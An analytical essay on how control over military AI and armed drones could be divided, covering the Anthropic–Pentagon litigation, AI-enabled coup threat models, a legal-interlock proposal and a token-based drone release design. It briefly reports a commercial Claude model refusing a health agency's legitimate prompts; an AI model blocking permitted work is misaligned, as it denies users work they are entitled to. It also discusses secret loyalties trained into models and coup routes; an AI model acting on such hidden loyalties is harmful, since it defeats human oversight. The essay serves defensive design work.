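Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found nothing in the government's evidence to explain how. Once Claude is on a military system, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or read what users type. The government version has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor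 cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The two limits were only contractual, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. This evidence comes from Anthropic's declarations, but the government did not rebut it and eventually backed away from its claim about a back door.

Anthropic had some influence over Claude through training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody had meant to obstruct the agency, but the episode shows that behaviour trained into a model can block a user without a remote switch.

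The federal appeals court in Washington gave more weight to this influence when it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, in a separate case under a different law. Anthropic had said that it has no kill switch. The court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might use this power to stop Claude from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at subversion and deceit, whereas Anthropic had enforced its terms openly.

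Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case.

The two courts disagree less about the technology than their rulings suggest. The California court stressed that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. That testing would probably catch a version that refused many ordinary military requests, but it is less reliable at catching one that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. Anthropic also could not force a new version on anyone. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes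 an executive's declaration that updates needed the approval of both the government and its cloud provider. At worst, the Pentagon would have had to keep using an ageing model while it looked for another supplier. Anthropic could have limited the Pentagon's use of Claude only slowly, and could not have stopped an operation that had already begun.

Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). As an example, Michael later said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, the arrangement would have been awkward in a war. But the Pentagon would only have been promising to call, and no weapon would have needed the company's answer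 to work.

The Pentagon also turned elsewhere easily, and OpenAI, a competitor, announced a deal with it within hours of the break. Hegseth had earlier threatened to blacklist Anthropic or to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to get Claude without the limits. A command could dismiss or coerce a custodian in that position at will.

A second body would need both a switch and agreed rules for using it. SpaceX had only the switch, and Anthropic had only written rules. The body would also have to be much harder to replace than Anthropic was.

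### Proposals for dividing control

People who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader could replace people who might refuse with machines that would not. They worry about AI systems loyal only to the heads of an institution, secret loyalties trained into a model, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from their research institute, Forethought, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, and warns that even established democracies are at risk.

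Among other measures, Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. These measures divide the force itself. If 200 drones were split equally among four commanders, one disloyal commander would have 50 and could use them immediately, whereas a commander without enabling tokens could not use any. But dividing the force works even when every radio link is down, because nobody has to send or renew a permission. The limit on each person would be hard to apply, since nobody knows how many drones a coup would take, and 50 might be enough to surround a parliament.

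Buying from several suppliers protects against a different danger, a secret loyalty built into one company's software. If one company built the software for all 200 drones, a secret loyalty could affect all of them, but if two companies each supplied half, it could affect only 100. The same reasoning suggests buying the release devices and the main computers from different companies.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a second code. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation and turn the system's orders into rules. A separate program, called a legal interlock, would check every action against those rules before it happened, and could allow it, refuse it, pass it on or refer it to a named person.

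A defence force could require several officers, each with a separately run interlock, to approve certain types of attack. Each approval would contribute one share of a credential, and the system could use force only after receiving enough shares, so one compromised interlock could not authorise an attack.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a neat way of making such shares in 1979, and AULA could use it or another method. Suppose the secret is 4, and any two of three officers should be able to recover it. Pick a random number, say 3, and give each officer a share:

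share for officer x = 3x + 4 (mod 7)

Officers 1, 2 and 3 get the shares 0, 3 and 6. Officers 1 and 2 together can see that the shares rise by 3 at each step, so they subtract 3 from officer 1's share to get the secret, 0 − 3 = 4 (mod 7). Officer 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because all seven possible secrets fit a share of 0.

AULA is also designed to handle lost communication links. Before launch, commanders would load limits on the area, time and types of target into the system, and its authority would lapse when it reached those limits. If a cancellation got through, the hardware would stop the system. In the paper's worked example, a search and rescue drone flies in mountains where it is likely to lose its signal. An onboard chip checks each manoeuvre and blocks any outside the plan, with or without a connection.

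This is a serious attempt to make approval a condition that software cannot skip, but it is not yet a defence against a seizure of power. In the military version, the officers who approve an attack could all answer to the same commander, who might also control the people who decide how many approvals an attack needs. "Separately administered" interlocks would then offer little protection against that commander, though they would still protect well against a hacker. Blycha and colleagues also leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and the simulations that would measure how well AULA works have yet to be done.

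### A force of 200 drones

A simpler design makes it easier to see what a second body could achieve. Suppose a force has 200 armed drones with two weapons each, and works like this:

1. The command signs an order that names the drones, the targets and the times.
2. A second body, outside the command, sends each drone an enabling token. It is valid for that drone only, for two releases and for six hours.
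3. The drone's main computer checks the order, flies the mission and asks for power to release a weapon.
4. A separate release device checks the token and supplies the power only if the token is valid.
5. Every hour the drone tries to get a new token, which replaces the old one.

The token limits the weapon, the number of uses and the time, but not the target.

| What the plotters control | What they can do at once | What they can do after six hours without new tokens |
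|---|---|---|
| The command | Use up to 400 releases | Fly the drones, but not fire |
| The second body | Withhold tokens, but not order an attack | Keep the force disarmed |
| Both bodies | Use the whole force | Not relevant, since they can issue new tokens |
| One update system for all the software | Use the whole force once the update is installed | The same |

If the plotters capture the command, the drones accept their orders as genuine. Each of the 200 drones has two releases, so the plotters can use up to 400 before the tokens lapse. The second body can send a cancellation, but it may not reach the drones if the plotters control the radios.

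The six hours start only when the second body stops issuing tokens. If it takes three hours to notice the seizure, the plotters can fire for up to nine hours. During the first three they could also land drones, reload them and collect fresh tokens, so the total could exceed 400. The second body would have to compare each request with the number of weapons the drone had already used, and ask where those weapons went.

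New tokens must replace old ones for the same reason. If tokens added up, a drone that collected six hourly tokens would have 12 releases, and the force would have 2,400.

Plotters who capture only the enabling body, which controls the tokens, cannot tell a drone where to go or what to hit. They can disarm the force by refusing to renew its tokens, which might suit a foreign enemy or people planning a coup with other troops. They could also issue generous tokens to everybody. Nothing would appear to change, but a later plotter in the command would find the whole force enabled.

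**Capture of both.** The design then offers no protection, except that the plotters first had to win over two organisations instead of one.

If an attack or power cut stops the second body from responding, the loyal command can use the tokens it already has for up to six hours, after which the force locks. The release device cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken link, but the command's staff can if the second body always sends a signed refusal when it means to refuse. They then know whether to contest the refusal or repair the link.

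Several enabling bodies would make silence less likely. Suppose that one body has a 5 per cent chance of being out of contact in a crisis, and a 1 per cent chance of falling under plotters' control. If there were three such bodies, and tokens from any two would enable a drone, the force would lock only if at least two were silent:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

If plotters have a 1 per cent chance of controlling each body, the same calculation gives a 0.03 per cent chance that they control two. Both risks fall, whereas most safeguards reduce one but raise the other. But this holds only if the three bodies are independent, and three offices in the same capital could all stop responding at once.

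### How long a token should last

A short token limits how long a rogue command can fight, but it also gives a loyal command less time to obtain a renewal. If each renewal attempt independently has a 70 per cent chance of success, a token that allows one attempt has a 30 per cent chance of expiring without renewal. For a six-hour token that allows six attempts, the chance is 0.3^6, or about 0.07 per cent.

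| Length of token | Attempts before it lapses | Chance that all fail | Average number of drones that lock, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 30% | 60 |
| 2 hours | 2 | 9% | 18 |
| 3 hours | 3 | 2.7% | about 5 |
| 6 hours | 6 | 0.07% | 0.15 |
| 12 hours | 12 | 0.00005% | 0.0001 |

One-hour tokens would be far too short, since 60 of the 200 drones would lock in the first hour. With six-hour tokens, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one drone locks before it gets a new token. Twelve-hour tokens would almost remove that risk, but they would give a rogue command another six hours before its drones locked. On these figures, three to six hours seems about right.

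The drawback of frequent renewal is that it keeps nearly every token fresh, so if the second body stops renewing them, most drones can still fire for hours and then lose that ability almost all at once. Suppose it stops just after an hourly round, when about 140 drones have a token from that round and another 42 have one from the round before. Five hours later, the 140 can still fire, with 280 releases between them, but an hour after that none can.

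Expiry also doesn't help much against a quick attack. If the drones are already in the air near their targets, 200 of them could use 400 releases within minutes. A one-hour token would then be as bad as a 12-hour one, and only the number of tokens would matter. If the second body enabled 20 drones in peacetime and the rest in an emergency, a surprise seizure would yield 40 releases instead of 400. The second body would have to resist monthly requests to enable a few more drones, even though each request might sound reasonable.

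The second body's approval would also have to avoid becoming a formality. Two hundred drones each requesting a token every hour would make 4,800 requests a day, too many for any staff to consider individually. Blycha and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that people who review too many requests end up approving them by reflex. In practice, people at the second body would approve a mission, and a computer would renew its tokens until somebody intervened. Their main job would be to notice when something had gone wrong, so they would need their own information about where the drones were and what they were doing. If all of it came from the command, plotters there could report that everything was normal.

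### Who signs the updates

Even if the command and the second body guard their keys perfectly, they could lose control of the force to whoever signs its software updates. Using one update system for both the main computers and the release devices would undo their separation, just as putting both checks on one computer would.

The Anthropic case is more relevant to control over new versions than to control over tokens. Anthropic could not interfere with a model in use, but the appeals court still thought that making the next version gave the company power over the Pentagon. In a drone force, a contractor, a military software office or the second body itself would likewise have some control if it wrote the next version, even without a key to the current one.

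The design could require both the command and the second body to sign any change to the release devices, so that neither could quietly remove the other's check. Claude's updates already worked roughly like this, since they needed approval from both the government and its cloud provider. But two signatures are useful only if both bodies understand what they are signing, so the second body would need either engineers who could read the program or a proof that the new version still required a valid token.

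Updates could also be made slow on purpose. Suppose two technicians have to open each drone to change its release device, and the job takes half an hour. Updating 200 drones in ten hours would take ten pairs, and some of those 20 people would probably wonder why they were doing it. A radio update could reach the whole force before anyone questioned it. The force could also update 20 drones first and wait a few days before doing the rest, so that a bad update would reach only a tenth of the drones while people looked for problems.

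The drawback is that a genuine fault in a release device would take longer to fix, but this seems acceptable because the device's program is small and should rarely need to change.

### Objections to dividing control

Jamming is probably the most serious military objection. The 0.07 per cent figure assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but an enemy who jams a whole region makes them all fail together. Within six hours, the enemy would have disarmed every drone there without shooting any down. The best reply is to match the token's duration to the mission. If 30 drones have to fly for ten hours through a jammed area, the second body could give them ten-hour tokens before launch and leave the other 170 on six-hour tokens. A command that turned rogue just after launch would then have 60 releases for up to ten hours and 340 for up to six. This works for a raid, but a force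 that expected jamming everywhere for weeks would need tokens that lasted for weeks, and the second body would then restrain it very little.

A second body need not slow down a force under attack, even when a missile can reach a base within minutes. A drone's release device checks its token on board in a fraction of a second, so the second body causes delay only when the command wants more authority than it already has. Purely defensive weapons could have tokens that last for months. A gun that can hit only incoming missiles would be of little use in a coup, though designers would have to make sure that it could not hit anything else. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already exempts from its senior review some human-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack.

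The command and the second body could also disagree even if both were loyal. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that the California ruling paid too little attention to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vital AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A second body with a working switch would create more of this uncertainty than Anthropic could. Hegseth's complaint about a veto, which was not true of Anthropic, would be true of this body.

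Agreeing beforehand on what the second body may refuse would help a good deal. It might check only that an order comes from the lawful commander and that the drones, dates and area fit a mission approved by someone with authority, with no say over tactics. Governments could also set a deadline for its answer, but they would then have to decide how to treat a missed deadline. Treating silence as consent would let plotters bypass the second body by cutting it off, while treating it as refusal would let that body block a lawful operation by doing nothing. For weapons that could help someone take over a country, refusal seems the safer rule, provided that the force has other means of defending itself in the meantime.

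Military planners would then ask for an emergency override. An override that enables all 200 drones is another unlock code, and if the command holds it, the command can both order and enable an attack. The Air Force lets commanders depart from specific nuclear safety rules in an emergency, so a similar exception here is easy to imagine. The planners' request is reasonable, because an enemy might destroy the second body on the first day of a war. A limited override would meet much of their concern. It might enable 20 drones for two hours, require several people to act together and send an alarm to people outside the command. Plotters who used it would get 40 releases, and the alarm would expose them. If any of the second body's backup sites survived, they could enable the rest of the force.

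Collusion is the hardest objection to answer. No arrangement of keys can stop two bodies that have agreed to act together, and both might already be loyal to the same leader. A leader who appoints the heads of both and can dismiss them may not need to persuade them. Different appointment rules for each body, fixed terms and records that outsiders can inspect would make collusion harder to arrange and easier to discover. These safeguards all depend on laws and people, and a government willing to break the law could change or ignore them. But this would probably take time, and the change itself would be a warning.

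The two bodies could also fail together without any collusion between their staff. If both used the same AI model, one to plan missions and the other to look for suspicious requests, a secret loyalty of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe would affect both at once, and an unintentional error could too. Blycha and colleagues suggest running the overseeing AI on a different model. They also propose letting it narrow a system's authority or ask for another approval, but never widen that authority. Under such a rule, a faulty or disloyal AI at the second body might wrongly withhold tokens or miss a warning sign, but it could not enable a drone that people there had not approved.
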